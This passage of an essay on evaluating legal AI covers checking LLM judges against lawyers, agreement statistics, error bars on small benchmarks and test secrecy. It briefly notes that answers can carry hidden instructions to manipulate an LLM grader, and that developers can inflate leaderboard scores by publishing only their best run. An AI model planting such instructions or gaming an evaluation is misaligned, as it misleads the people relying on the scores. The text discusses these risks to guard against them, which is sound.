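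Nagl objects that the two figures are not like for like, and a simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose three experts mark yes-or-no criteria, and each is right 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

The majority of the three is right more often than any one of them:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

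A judge that is also right 80 percent of the time agrees with that majority on:

0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104 = 0.74

An expert on the panel has a further advantage, because their own vote helps decide the majority. All three experts agree on 52 percent of the criteria, and two of the three agree on the other 48 percent. An expert therefore matches the majority on 84 percent of the criteria on average (0.52 + 0.48 × 2/3).

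| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| One expert with another | 68% |
| An equally good judge with the majority of three experts | 74% |
| An expert with a majority that includes their own vote | 84% |

The judge in this example is as accurate as each expert, yet it seems six points better in one comparison and ten points worse in the other. A judge would need to be right only 73 percent of the time to reach 68 percent agreement with the majority, but about 93 percent of the time to reach 84 percent.

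In their text, Drozdov and colleagues describe their 83.4 percent as agreement with the majority, but in the note to their results they describe it as agreement between pairs of attorneys. Their reported kappa of .64 suggests that the figure is for pairs. The majority marked 67.7 percent of the criteria as met, so two attorneys would agree on about 56 percent by chance, and 83.4 percent agreement between them would give a kappa of about .62. If 83.4 percent were agreement with a majority that included the attorney's own vote, kappa between two attorneys would be only about .24.

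If the 83.4 percent figure describes agreement between pairs of attorneys, all three agreed on about 75 percent of the criteria, and each matched the majority on about 92 percent on average. That is higher than the judge's 87.4 percent, so the website's claim would be false. But this comparison favors the attorneys, because each attorney's own vote counted toward the majority. The fairest test is how often the judge agreed with one attorney at a time. The published totals show only that this rate is between 79 and 87.5 percent. The 83.4 percent for two attorneys is in the middle of that range, so GPT-5.4 could agree with an attorney slightly more or slightly less often than another attorney would.

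Overall agreement also doesn't show which kind of mistake a judge tends to make. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 matched the majority equally often, but Gemini wrongly failed 9.7 percent of the criteria and wrongly passed 2.9 percent, while GPT-5.4 wrongly failed 7.0 percent and wrongly passed 5.6 percent. Under the all-pass rule, one wrongly failed criterion fails the whole answer, so Drozdov and colleagues sensibly preferred GPT-5.4, whose errors were more balanced. On whole answers, GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority 86.7 percent of the time, compared with 87.9 percent for the attorneys.

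Drozdov and colleagues also checked whether judges favored models from their own provider. Each judge agreed least with the attorneys on answers from those models, which they take as a sign that no judge was lenient toward them. But a lenient judge would also disagree more with the attorneys on those answers. To tell whether a judge was lenient, they would need to check whether the extra disagreements raised or lowered the scores.

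### Validation figures from other benchmarks

Other benchmarks also differ in what they compare.

| Benchmark | Judge | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| PRBench | 80.2% agreement with experts | 79.6% agreement with one another |
| LexRubric | 79.4% agreement with one expert, kappa .59 | Not reported |
| BenGER | Correlation of .76 with the mean of three reviewers | Intraclass correlation of .63 for one reviewer |
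| PLawBench | Correlation of .72 to .86 with experts | Correlation of .84 to .88 between one expert and the experts' mean |

If both PRBench figures compare single graders, PRBench's judge is about as good as another expert. The PLawBench figures, which Nagl collected, may favor the experts, because including an expert's own scores in the mean raises that expert's correlation with it.

For BenGER, Nagl and colleagues compared their judge with the mean of three reviewers, which has a reliability of about .84. Another reviewer as good as those three should correlate with that mean at about:

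√(0.63 × 0.84) = 0.73

The judge's .76 is close to that, so the judge did about as well as another reviewer would have. But Nagl adds that the judge and the reviewers disagreed most about presentation and about results that a candidate had reached by a different route from the model solution. The German rule on defensible answers protects those results.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LexRubric*, tested a judge on Chinese legal consultations and exam questions. Three experts scored six models' answers to 50 tasks. The judge and the experts put 90 percent of the pairs of models in the same order. Three alternative judges agreed with the main judge on about 99 percent of pairs. This higher agreement may not mean that language models share a view that experts don't, because the alternative judges ranked all 18 models in the benchmark, including four that scored below 20 percent and that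 any judge would put last.

Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, built a language-model judge that grades answers to questions about contracts without a reference answer. They interviewed four lawyers, who said they check an answer one assertion at a time, and the judge does the same. For an answer about payment terms, it marks the 45-day deadline for invoices as correct and a remark about order forms as irrelevant, and notes that the answer omits when the supplier may suspend its services.

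LeMAJ's relevance scores correlated with legal experts' scores at .37 on the company's own contracts and .35 on questions from LegalBench. These correlations are weak, but no other automatic method exceeded .25. For correctness, Nagl reports correlations of .26 and .70. Splitting answers into separate points seems to help human graders too, since the experts' agreement on correctness rose from .77 to .88 when they graded point by point.

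On the LegalBench questions, a rival judge put 45 percent of answers in the same relevance band as the experts, compared with 35 percent for LeMAJ. But the rival's scores were almost uncorrelated with the experts' scores. It often matched their band because it gave nearly every answer close to full marks, and about half the answers deserved them. Comparing the judges by percentage alone would therefore favor the rival, even though it couldn't tell good answers from bad ones.

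Paired comparison doesn't solve the problem, though it brought GPT-5.4's rankings closer to the attorneys' on the JudgmentBench tasks. According to Nagl, the correlation between them was .38 when the model compared answers and .20 when it used the rubrics.

### Three examiners and 26 models

All these figures average over easy and contested items. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. Eight language models and 42 people preparing for the Thai bar exam answered three essay questions in a mock exam. The three examiners, who had written the questions and reference answers, didn't know that some of the candidates were language models.

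The examiners and 26 models then graded the same 15 answers, five to each question. Every grader had the question, the official grading rules and the reference answer. Under the rules, the grade depends on both whether the result is correct and how good the reasoning is. A correct result earns 7 or 8 points out of 10 if the reasoning is good, 5 or 6 if it is acceptable, and at most 1 if it is unusable. The rules don't define the exact boundaries between these categories.

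Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between graders, was .36 for the examiners and .77 for three leading models. On two of the questions, where the rules were explicit enough, both groups reached .75. The difference came from the remaining question, about company directors' authority and outsiders who deal with a company in good faith. Three candidates got the right result without citing the section on good faith that decided the case.

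| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Three leading models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 to 6 |
| Second | 1 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 to 7 |
| Third | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 to 6 |

The examiners agreed that the results were correct but disagreed about the reasoning. On the first answer, for example, examiner A thought the missing section made the reasoning unusable, while B and C thought the candidate had made the argument in substance without naming the section. The rules allow either reading. The three leading models also noticed the omission every time. Without these three answers, alpha was .73 for the examiners and .79 for the models.

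None of the 26 models consistently graded the contested answers as A did. Twenty-two gave them an average of at least 5 points, and three gave averages between 4.5 and 4.9. GPT-5.4 Nano came closest to A, giving two of the answers 1 and 0.5 points but the other 5.5. The size, price and maker of a model made no clear difference.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that the models converge on the majority reading, but their data are stronger evidence that the models missed the strict reading than that they shared the lenient one. Sixteen models had averages within the 6 to 8 points that B and C gave, but four were just below that range and two were above it. The leading models often chose "acceptable", a category that none of the examiners used for the first answer.

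A model can also give the majority's grade for a different reason. GPT-5.4 Mini gave the three answers 7.5 or 8 points because their results were correct, even though its comments called the reasoning wrong or incomplete. The 26 models' grades are also not 26 independent opinions, because models learn from much of the same text and these all had the same instructions. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues withheld the reference answer from the three leading models, the models' agreement (alpha) fell from .77 to .47, so much of it came from having the same reference answer.

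The study is small. One examiner, A, dissented on three answers to one question, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the examiners' alpha runs from −.09 to .71. The examiners didn't regrade the answers or exchange reasons, and A might have changed those grades if they had. Still, A graded all three answers the same way, for a reason that fits the rules, so a careless error is unlikely.

### How selection removes the minority view

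PLawBench chose the judge that agreed most with a panel of experts. This method works against any judge that takes the minority view on contested answers. The examiners' average grades for the three Thai answers were 5.3, 5.0 and 4.8. A judge that copied examiner A would differ from these averages by 3.7 points, while one that copied examiner B would differ by 1.6.

A judge that gave all three answers 5 points would do best, with an average difference of less than 0.2, although no examiner gave any of them a 5. If the benchmark maker used the majority verdict instead of the average, a judge that always sided with B and C would do best, and A's reading would still be lost.

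Comparing the judge with one expert at a time makes the figures fairer but doesn't bring the minority view back. Suppose 70 percent of lawyers would accept an earn-out clause and 30 percent would reject it, both for good reasons. Two lawyers chosen at random agree on:

0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58

If 70 percent of lawyers accept a clause, a language model judge that always accepts it agrees with a randomly chosen lawyer 70 percent of the time. This is higher than the rate at which lawyers agree with one another, because the judge always gives the majority answer. On contested criteria, a judge's higher agreement rate may therefore show only that it follows the majority.

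This matters more for drafting than for Legal Research Bench, whose makers left out questions attorneys couldn't agree on. If two of the three lawyers on a panel prefer to measure the buyer's effort against that of similar companies, the judge that best matches the panel will tend to mark down drafts that measure it against the buyer's own practice. It will apply that preference to every system on the leaderboard, and developers who tune their systems to the judge will spread it further.

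### What a rubric or model answer adds

More guidance can make a judge agree better with people, but not reliably. Nagl reviews a study in which GPT-5 graded German law exam scripts, only 71 in criminal law and 16 in public law. A grading scheme raised its agreement with the human graders more than a sample solution did, and having both raised it most. The study measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more heavily. With neither aid, kappa was .31 in criminal law and .58 in public law, and with both it was .60 and .91. But the same additions lowered GPT-5.1's agreement, so someone who replaces a judge with a newer model has to validate it again, even if the rubric stays the same.

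Detailed guidance also failed in a Polish study that Nagl describes. Candidates for the country's public-procurement appeals board take an exam in which they write a judgment. Language models wrote three such judgments, and a language model graded them using the exam committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis. It gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100, while the committee gave them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors.

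Adding up criteria could produce a gap like this even if the judge applied most of them correctly. For example, an earn-out with the mistyped $60 million target might lose only one criterion, although no seller could use it. The Polish researchers didn't test whether a list of errors that fail an answer outright would have caught the failed judgments. The study included only three judgments, so it can't show how often judges make this mistake.

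People can also manipulate LLM judges, for instance by hiding instructions to the grader in an answer.

### A test for replacing an expert

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) offers a fairer comparison than the usual agreement figures. A researcher leaves out one expert and checks, item by item, whether the model's judgment or that expert's is closer to the judgments of the remaining experts, who alone set the standard. The researcher repeats this for each expert.

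For each item, the expert gets 1 if they are at least as close to the others as the model is, and otherwise 0. The model gets a score in the same way. The average difference between the expert's scores and the model's, d, shows how much better the expert did. Because the model is cheaper, the researcher allows it to be worse by a chosen amount, ε, and calculates:

t = (d − ε) / (s / √n)

Here n is the number of items, and s is the standard deviation of the differences. The model counts as beating the expert if t is low enough that the result is unlikely to be due to chance. If the model beats at least half of the experts, the researcher may use it in place of a human grader.

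Suppose a lawyer is at least as close to her colleagues as the model is on 90 of 100 earn-out drafts, and the model is at least as close as she is on 80. Then d is 0.10 and s is 0.54. With an allowance of 0.20, t is −1.85, which is low enough for the model to pass at the usual 5 percent level. The model "beats" the lawyer even though she did better. Accepting a worse judge can be reasonable when there are thousands of answers to grade, but anyone who reports that a judge passed should also report the allowance.

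Two judges passed this test on the human-written solutions in BenGER. According to Nagl, the judge for LEXam, a benchmark of Swiss law exams, passed against three experts whose kappa with one another was only .49. When experts agree that little, the test is easier to pass, because each expert's grades are often far from the others'.

Passing also doesn't show that a model represents the minority view. A judge that graded the three contested Thai answers as B did would beat A, because its grades would be closer to B's and C's than A's were, and it would tie with B. It could pass without ever giving an answer the grade A would have given.

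*AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a newer test, which checks whether a model agrees with the human graders at least as well as they agree with each other, within a margin. The test uses individual grades instead of a majority verdict, which avoids the problem in Legal Research Bench's comparison. But a judge that always gives the most common verdict could still do well, as the 70 percent example shows.

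### Letting graders accept more than one verdict

The usual methods for checking a language model's grades against experts' grades make each expert choose one verdict, so a lawyer who thinks a clause could reasonably pass or fail can't record that view. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting graders mark every verdict they consider reasonable.

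Suppose lawyers review 100 clauses. They find 60 plainly acceptable, 20 plainly unacceptable and 20 on which either verdict is reasonable. When they have to choose, they accept those last 20. Judge X gets all 80 clear clauses right but rejects the other 20. Judge Y accepts those 20 but makes 10 mistakes on the clear clauses.

| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 80 clear clauses | 80 | 70 |
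| Same verdict as the lawyers on the other 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Agreement if lawyers must choose one verdict | 80% | 90% |
| Agreement if lawyers may mark both | 100% | 90% |

The usual validation would choose judge Y, which makes all the real mistakes. Collecting more forced choices wouldn't help, because the lawyers would keep accepting the same 20 clauses. Guerdan and colleagues prove that researchers can't in general recover the full set of acceptable verdicts from forced choices, even when graders make no mistakes. For a yes-or-no criterion, the remedy is to add a third option, "either verdict is reasonable".

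The third box could also save money. In simulations, judges chosen with one rating per item and a complete set of options did as well as judges chosen with three ratings per item and an incomplete set. A firm that pays lawyers to validate a judge would need only a third as many ratings.

Guerdan and colleagues also compared five commercial models as judges of toxic online comments. The judge that the usual methods selected performed up to 34 percent worse than the one their approach selected. However, the people who rated the comments had to choose a single label, so the researchers had to assume how often those who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". The best judge changed with that assumption. The effect could be quite different in size for contract drafts.

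A third box for "either" lets a tired lawyer avoid a decision, and every tick makes the test easier because no verdict on that item counts as wrong. If lawyers marked 60 of 100 clauses this way, even a poor judge would score well. The firm can limit this by requiring any lawyer who ticks "either" to write a sentence supporting each verdict, then having a second lawyer decide whether both verdicts are defensible.

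The third box also shows the firm where it shouldn't rely on the judge. In the earlier example, only eight of the 200 drafts were truly contested. A judge could apply the settled criteria to all 200, and lawyers who represent sellers could read those eight.

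## What a small held-out test set can show about the next case

Even if lawyers agreed on every grade for the firm's 40 earn-out drafts, the firm would know only how the system did on those 40 deals, not how it will do on the next one. Using the score on a held-out test set to predict that requires assuming that the next case comes from the same population as the test cases, as if someone had drawn them all at random from one large pool.

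Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, states this assumption openly by treating test questions as draws from an unseen "super-population" of questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions and is what matters to a law firm buying a drafting tool.

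Contracts, lawsuits and deals fit the assumption poorly because nobody draws them at random. The firm's files reflect its past clients, and lawyers change how they draft in response to earlier disputes. After the 2026 ruling on the Auris earn-out, for example, a seller's lawyer has a reason to specify what happens if a regulator closes the expected route to approval. Next year's earn-outs may therefore differ from last year's.

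### Which earlier cases count

Suppose the firm sorts all 40 drafts, 31 of which were accepted, by client and industry. It accepted the system's drafts in 18 of 20 deals for sellers and 13 of 20 for buyers. Five of the buyers were acquiring medical device makers, and only two of those five drafts were accepted. The firm's next client is selling a medical device company, and none of the earlier deals was for the seller of one. Her chance of getting an acceptable draft is 90 percent based on the deals for sellers, 40 percent based on the deals for device makers, and 77.5 percent based on all 40 deals.

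Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A single case belongs to many groups, each with its own success rate, and the data don't settle which rate applies. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that versions of it affect all the main accounts of probability except those that give little guidance about what to expect, although people often treat it as a problem only for those who define probability as a frequency. He proposes treating every probability as conditional. The draft has one chance of passing given that the client is a seller and another given that the company makes medical devices, and neither is the "real" one. He concedes that people must still decide which probability to act on.

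With thousands of deals, the firm could look up how the system did for sellers of device makers. With only 40, narrowing the set to the most similar deals leaves very few. The system passed on two of the five device-maker deals, which is consistent with any true pass rate from about 12 to 77 percent. That result is a reason to review the draft closely but a poor basis for a forecast.

### How wide the error bars are

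The standard error of a score is the typical distance between the score on a sample and the rate in the whole population. For a pass rate p on n independent tasks, it is:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

In November, Gemini 4 Argon led the board for Harvey's benchmark with 27.08 percent of 120 private tasks:

√(0.2708 × 0.7292 / 120) = 0.041

The standard error is about 4 points. A 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so it runs from 19 to 35 percent. The error bars on Vals AI's charts show one standard error, so they are about half as wide as this interval.

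The next four systems scored 25.00, 25.00, 23.75 and 23.33 percent. First and fifth place are 3.75 points apart, but the standard error of that gap, which reflects the uncertainty in both scores, is 5.6 points, so the scores alone are not enough to rank the top five. The highest-placed system that differs from the leader at the usual 5 percent significance level is GPT-6.2 Astra, in twelfth place with 16.25 percent.

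Even that cutoff is too lenient, because the leader is compared with 43 other systems, and about one in 20 comparisons between equally good systems will look significant by chance. A simple correction, dividing the 5 percent significance threshold by 43, moves the cutoff down to 26th place.

A better comparison takes into account that all the systems did the same tasks. Miller recommends subtracting one system's score from the other's on each question and calculating the standard error of those differences, which removes much of the noise from some questions being harder than others. Suppose one system passes 33 of 120 tasks, another passes 28, and 24 of the tasks they pass are the same. Then the first system passes 9 tasks that the second fails, and the second passes 4 that the first fails. If each of those 13 tasks were equally likely to favor either system, a split at least that uneven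 would occur about 27 percent of the time, so the first system's lead could easily be luck. For the actual gap of 3.75 points to be significant, the two systems' results would have to correlate at about .88, meaning that they passed and failed almost the same tasks.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extended this method to any number of models. Mandujano Reyes applied it to six models that answered the same 1,497 questions, and found that claims about which model ranked higher held up only after he accounted for both the pairing and the number of comparisons.

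Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions a test needs. In his example, detecting a three-point difference 80 percent of the time takes 969 questions. By the same formula, if two systems' true pass rates were 27.1 and 23.3 percent and their results correlated at .5, telling them apart would take about 1,050 tasks, nearly nine times as many as the private set contains. Expert tasks are expensive. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, cite a set of 510 labeled contracts that cost an estimated $2 million.

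### Eleven questions, and sixty matters without an error

Breaking results down by subject makes the samples smaller still. Only 11 of the 208 private questions in Legal Research Bench concern immigration law, and the best systems got six of them right. Drozdov and colleagues report this as 54.5 percent. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval for results like this one. With z = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, it is:

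(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For six out of 11, this gives a range of 28 to 79 percent. Gemini 4 Carbon, which leads the whole benchmark, got five right, one short of a tie for the lead in immigration. With 91 systems on the leaderboard, some will also do well by luck. If 30 of them had a true rate of 35 percent, we would expect four or five of those 30 to get at least six right.

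Benchmark makers more often use the normal approximation, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Miller recommended this method in 2024, when most benchmark reports gave no error bars. Bowyer and colleagues showed that it works badly in small tests. In their simulations, where the true rate was known, the 95 percent intervals from 100-question tests contained that rate only 92.5 percent of the time. The method fails completely when a system gets every question right or every question wrong. Several systems got none of the 11 immigration questions right, which gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0 to 0 percent, whereas the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 26 percent.

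Bowyer and colleagues agree that the normal approximation is adequate for tests with thousands of questions. They decline to name a safe minimum, and argue that the alternatives are about as easy to use and no worse on large tests.

A clean record on a small test set doesn't show that serious errors are rare. Suppose a firm checks 60 matters and finds no serious error. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁶⁰, which falls to 5 percent when p is 4.9 percent. So the firm can't rule out a rate of nearly one in 20 with 95 percent confidence. At that rate, 200 drafts a year would include about ten with a serious error. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 percent, the firm would have to check 299 matters and find no serious error.

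These calculations treat each task as independent, and legal tasks often aren't. Suppose the 40 earn-out tasks came from only eight deals, with five clauses from each. A system that misunderstands a deal will probably get several of its clauses wrong. If results within a deal correlate at .5, the 40 tasks contain about as much information as 13 independent ones:

40 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 13.3

The standard error of the firm's 77.5 percent then rises from 6.6 to 11.4 points. Miller found a similar effect on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, where the standard error tripled once he allowed for questions that shared a passage.

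### Whether to add tasks, graders or runs

A firm with money for more testing could write more tasks, hire more graders or have the system draft each clause several times. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, helps it choose. Classical test theory, according to NCME's *Introduction to Generalizability Theory Slides* (2025), puts all error into a single term, while generalizability theory divides the error among its sources. A first study estimates how much variation comes from each source, and further calculations predict the error for other combinations of tasks, graders and runs.

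For one system's average score, with n tasks, g graders who each grade every draft, and r runs per task, a simple version is:

error variance = T/n + G/g + D/(ng) + R/(nr)

T is the variance between tasks, since the system handles some deals better than others. G is the variance in how strict the graders are. D covers graders' disagreements about particular drafts, and R covers differences between the system's drafts of the same task. The standard error is the square root of the total.

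Suppose scores run from 0 to 100, T is 400, and D and R are both 100. The table shows the standard error in points for two values of G: 25, as when graders differ a good deal in strictness, and 1.

| Design | Strictness varies (G = 25) | Strictness is similar (G = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 tasks, one grader, one run | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| Add a second grader | 5.1 | 3.8 |
| Add a second run | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| Double the tasks to 80 | 5.7 | 2.9 |

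In the first column, adding a second grader reduces the error more than adding 40 tasks and costs much less, but in the second column it hardly matters. Even unlimited graders would only lower the error there to 3.5 points, because 40 deals are too few to represent the rest. A firm that only wants to compare two systems is closer to the second column even if its graders differ, as long as each grader grades both systems.

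*Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993) analyzed practical tests of schoolchildren, Navy machinists and Marine riflemen, whose tasks included giving CPR and installing a field telephone. Raters added almost no error. Between 48 and 82 percent of the variation arose because people who did well on one task did badly on another. Reaching a reliability of .80 would have taken between 8 and 35 tasks, depending on the test.

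*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports on a safety test in which three language models judged 141 responses. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8 percent of the error variance, and their disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7 percent. But on MMLU, which has an answer key, the questions accounted for about 80 percent.

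The difference probably comes from how much the scoring left to judgment. Examiners checked the riflemen's work step by step, while the safety judges disagreed mainly about a few borderline responses. Scores for contested drafting probably depend on both the deal and the grader, because deals differ widely and so do lawyers' standards. The firm could test this with a pilot in which three lawyers each grade two runs of each of ten tasks. At half an hour per grade and $400 an hour, these 60 grades would cost $12,000. Three lawyers would be enough to estimate only roughly how much strictness varies, but that would show whether it is a large part of the error.

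Adding tasks while keeping a single judge can mislead, because the interval narrows but the error from choosing that judge stays the same. Using votes from Chatbot Arena, Messing showed that intervals that ignore this error contain the true value less often as the data grow. Running the same judge repeatedly doesn't help either. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) points out that agreement between repeated runs of one model with one prompt supports conclusions only about that model and prompt.

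The theory also requires the firm to say which graders it would accept as interchangeable. A firm that represents sellers shouldn't include buyer's counsel in that group, since the formula would then count the difference between their clients' interests as random error. The firm must also decide which tasks are similar enough to belong in the same test.

### The chance that the next case is a new kind

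The statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate how much a sample has missed in 1953, crediting the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked as a wartime codebreaker. If N₁ items in a sample of N are the only ones of their kind, then:

chance that the next item is a new kind ≈ N₁ / N

We can see why by setting aside one item and treating it as the next case. It counts as new exactly when no other item is of the same kind. Doing this for each of the N items in turn gives N₁ new cases.

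Suppose 20 of the firm's 40 earn-outs are one of a kind, such as the only one for a drug company with a product still in trials. The chance that the next earn-out will be a new kind is then about 20/40, or one half. With so few deals, this estimate could easily be off by 10 or 20 percentage points.

The overall pass rate of 77.5 percent can still hold when the next case is likely to be of a new kind. If that case comes from the same pool as the test cases, the rate already accounts for new kinds, because half of the test cases were one of a kind. But the firm can learn more by separating the deals that had a counterpart from those that didn't. If the system passed on 18 of the 20 with a counterpart and 13 of the 20 without one, a reasonable forecast is 90 percent for a familiar kind of deal and 65 percent for a new kind. The second figure could be anywhere from 43 to 82 percent. It also applies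 only to deals from the same pool, so it doesn't cover an earn-out under a statute that didn't exist when the firm collected its files.

The estimated chance that the next deal will be of a new kind depends heavily on who sorts the deals. With only two kinds, "for a seller" and "for a buyer", none of the 40 deals is one of a kind, so the estimate is zero. Sorting by client, industry, profit measure, governing law and the client's finances could make every deal unique and raise the estimate to 100 percent. A vendor has reason to prefer broad kinds, which make its test look complete, while a competitor has reason to prefer narrow ones.

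Two deals can sensibly be treated as different kinds if the difference between them would lead a competent lawyer to draft the clause differently. A deal involving a medical device maker that needs regulatory approval would be a different kind from one involving a software company, while a deal with a company in Ohio might not be different from one with a company in Oregon. Lawyers will sometimes disagree about this too, so two of them should sort the deals independently before anyone sees the scores. If one lawyer finds 12 one-of-a-kind deals and the other finds 24, the firm should report the chance of a new kind as between 30 and 60 percent.

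### Secret tests and real files

Keeping a test private makes it harder to train on, but also makes its errors harder to find. Harvey could correct the 17 faulty criteria in its private set, but an outside lawyer had no way to look for them. Academics have less freedom to keep their tests private because, as Guha and colleagues note, journals and conferences typically require them to release their test data.

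A test set also becomes less secret with use. When a developer runs its model on its own servers, the test questions pass through them, so the test's maker depends on the developer's promise not to keep them. The scores also leak information. If a developer tries ten equally good versions of a system on 120 tasks and publishes only the best result, the published score will be about 4 points too high on average, assuming the versions' results correlate at .5 and each has a standard error of 4 points. That would be enough to move a system from fifth place to first on the November board. Averaging over several prompts and judges reduces this effect, and Messing found that it cut the potential range of gaming by about 43 percent in Chatbot Arena data.

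Drozdov and colleagues divide their 413 questions into five that are public, 200 that are available for license and 208 that stay private. They balanced the three parts for practice area, question type and difficulty, so a system that does much better on the licensed questions than on the private ones has probably been tuned to the licensed ones. An independent body could also hold the questions and run the test. NIST has started a program to evaluate AI models on blind data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Such a body could also pay a few lawyers from outside the benchmark to read a sample of the questions and answer keys under a duty of confidentiality.

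Test makers must also choose between invented matters and real ones. Invented matters raise no confidentiality problem, but their facts may be too tidy. Guha and colleagues warn that vendors can only approximate how lawyers use their tools, because client confidentiality prevents vendors from watching lawyers work. Real files include missing pages and clients who change their minds, but most of these files can't leave the firm because of privilege.

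A law firm can test the leading systems on both a published set of invented deals and ten of its own closed files. Ten files are too few to rank the systems, but they can reveal kinds of mistakes that the systems didn't make on the invented deals, such as relying on a draft that a later email had replaced.

### Answers that go out of date

A correct answer key can become wrong after a new statute or ruling. If 3 percent of the answers in a 208-question set went out of date each year, about 18 would be wrong after three years, and a system that had kept up with the law would lose points for answering those questions correctly. On the Legal Research Bench leaderboard, a single question separated first place from the next three systems, so even one outdated answer could change the leader.

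Drozdov and colleagues label questions that depend on whether a rule is still good law or how it has changed. Systems passed 27.3 percent of these, close to the 28.4 percent they passed overall, so checking whether a rule is current doesn't seem to be a special weakness. A lawyer could also use the label to decide which answers to recheck first. Each answer key should carry a date and a jurisdiction, and the task instructions should tell the system to answer as of that date. An old question then remains a valid test of the law at that time, though newer models may have read the later rulings.

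### Fresh cases, varied cases and the case in hand

Writing new questions for every round deals with both leaks and outdated answers. At four attorney-hours per question and $400 an hour, replacing the 208 private questions would cost about $333,000 each time. New questions also make it harder to measure progress, because a higher score may only mean the new round was easier. With 120 tasks per round and pass rates near 27 percent, an improvement of less than about 11 points could be due to chance. The test maker can reduce this problem by running some of last year's systems on the new tasks.

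In another approach, the test maker takes a single matter, changes one fact at a time, and checks whether the draft changes when it should and not otherwise. The table applies this to the sale of the greenhouse-sensor company, starting from a draft for the seller.

| Change in the facts | What the draft should do |
|---|---|
| The client is now the buyer | Reduce the buyer's duties |
| The buyer promotes its own products harder than similar companies do | Give more weight to the inward-facing standard |
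| The seller must close before a loan falls due | Ask for less, to avoid delay |
| The company makes thermostats instead of sensors | Keep the same protections |
| The parties have different names | Change only the names |

This suits contested work because lawyers who prefer different clauses may still agree on how a fact should affect the choice. One may favor the outward-facing standard and another the inward-facing one, but both would expect a draft for the buyer to require less of the buyer. The last two rows also matter. Kearns cites studies in which paraphrasing a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem drastically changed models' scores. A legal system with the same weakness might protect one seller well and the next one badly for no legal reason.

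A test set of 40 versions of one sale contains only one independent case. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats each question and all its paraphrases as a single unit when estimating error. By the same reasoning, ten sales with four versions each would be better evidence of how the system will handle the next sale than one sale with 40 versions. The 40 versions would still show which facts the system tends to overlook, so a reviewing lawyer would know what to check.

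The firm can also rely less on forecasting and check the draft it is about to send. A lawyer can compare every figure with the agreed terms, which would catch a $60 million target that should be $6 million. The lawyer can then work out what the seller would receive if the business earned $5.4 million after the buyer moved its sales staff. Running the system several times and comparing the drafts may reveal a choice it makes inconsistently, but drafts that agree can all contain the same mistake.

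These checks can be wrong, but they make the firm less dependent on choosing the right reference class. Suppose a check catches 80 percent of seriously flawed drafts and wrongly flags 10 percent of sound ones. If 10 percent of drafts are seriously flawed, about 2.4 percent of those that pass the check will be. If the next deal is of a harder kind, where 30 percent of drafts are seriously flawed, the figure is 8.7 percent. The firm may not know which kind of deal it has, but the check reduces the difference in flaw rates from 20 percentage points to about six. These figures assume that the check works equally well on both kinds of deal. The firm can test this by planting errors in old drafts of each kind and counting how many its lawyers find.

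## Evidence from case outcomes, trials with lawyers and tools in use

A law firm could also look at whether its clients win their lawsuits and whether sellers collect their earn-outs, instead of using a test set. A grader's taste doesn't affect these results, but many things besides the quality of the legal work do, including which disputes reach a court.

### Why tried cases are a poor sample

Priest and Klein argued in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984) that disputes that go to trial are not a random sample of all disputes. Trials are expensive, so two sides that expect roughly the same result do better by settling. The cases that go to trial are mostly those in which the sides disagree about who will win.

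Suppose the seller of the greenhouse-sensor company sues for her $10 million earn-out, and a trial would cost each side $1 million more than a settlement. The case is close, and she puts her chance of winning at 50 percent while the buyer puts it at 16 percent. She won't settle for less than $4 million, which is the $5 million she expects from a trial minus her costs. The buyer won't pay more than $2.6 million, which is the $1.6 million it expects to lose plus its costs. They go to trial because no settlement satisfies both of them.

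If her case is strong, she might put her chance at 99.9 percent and the buyer might put it at 97.8 percent. She now expects about $9 million from a trial and the buyer expects to lose about $10.8 million, so any settlement between those figures suits both. In general, the parties go to trial when:

seller's estimate − buyer's estimate > extra cost of a trial for both sides / amount at stake

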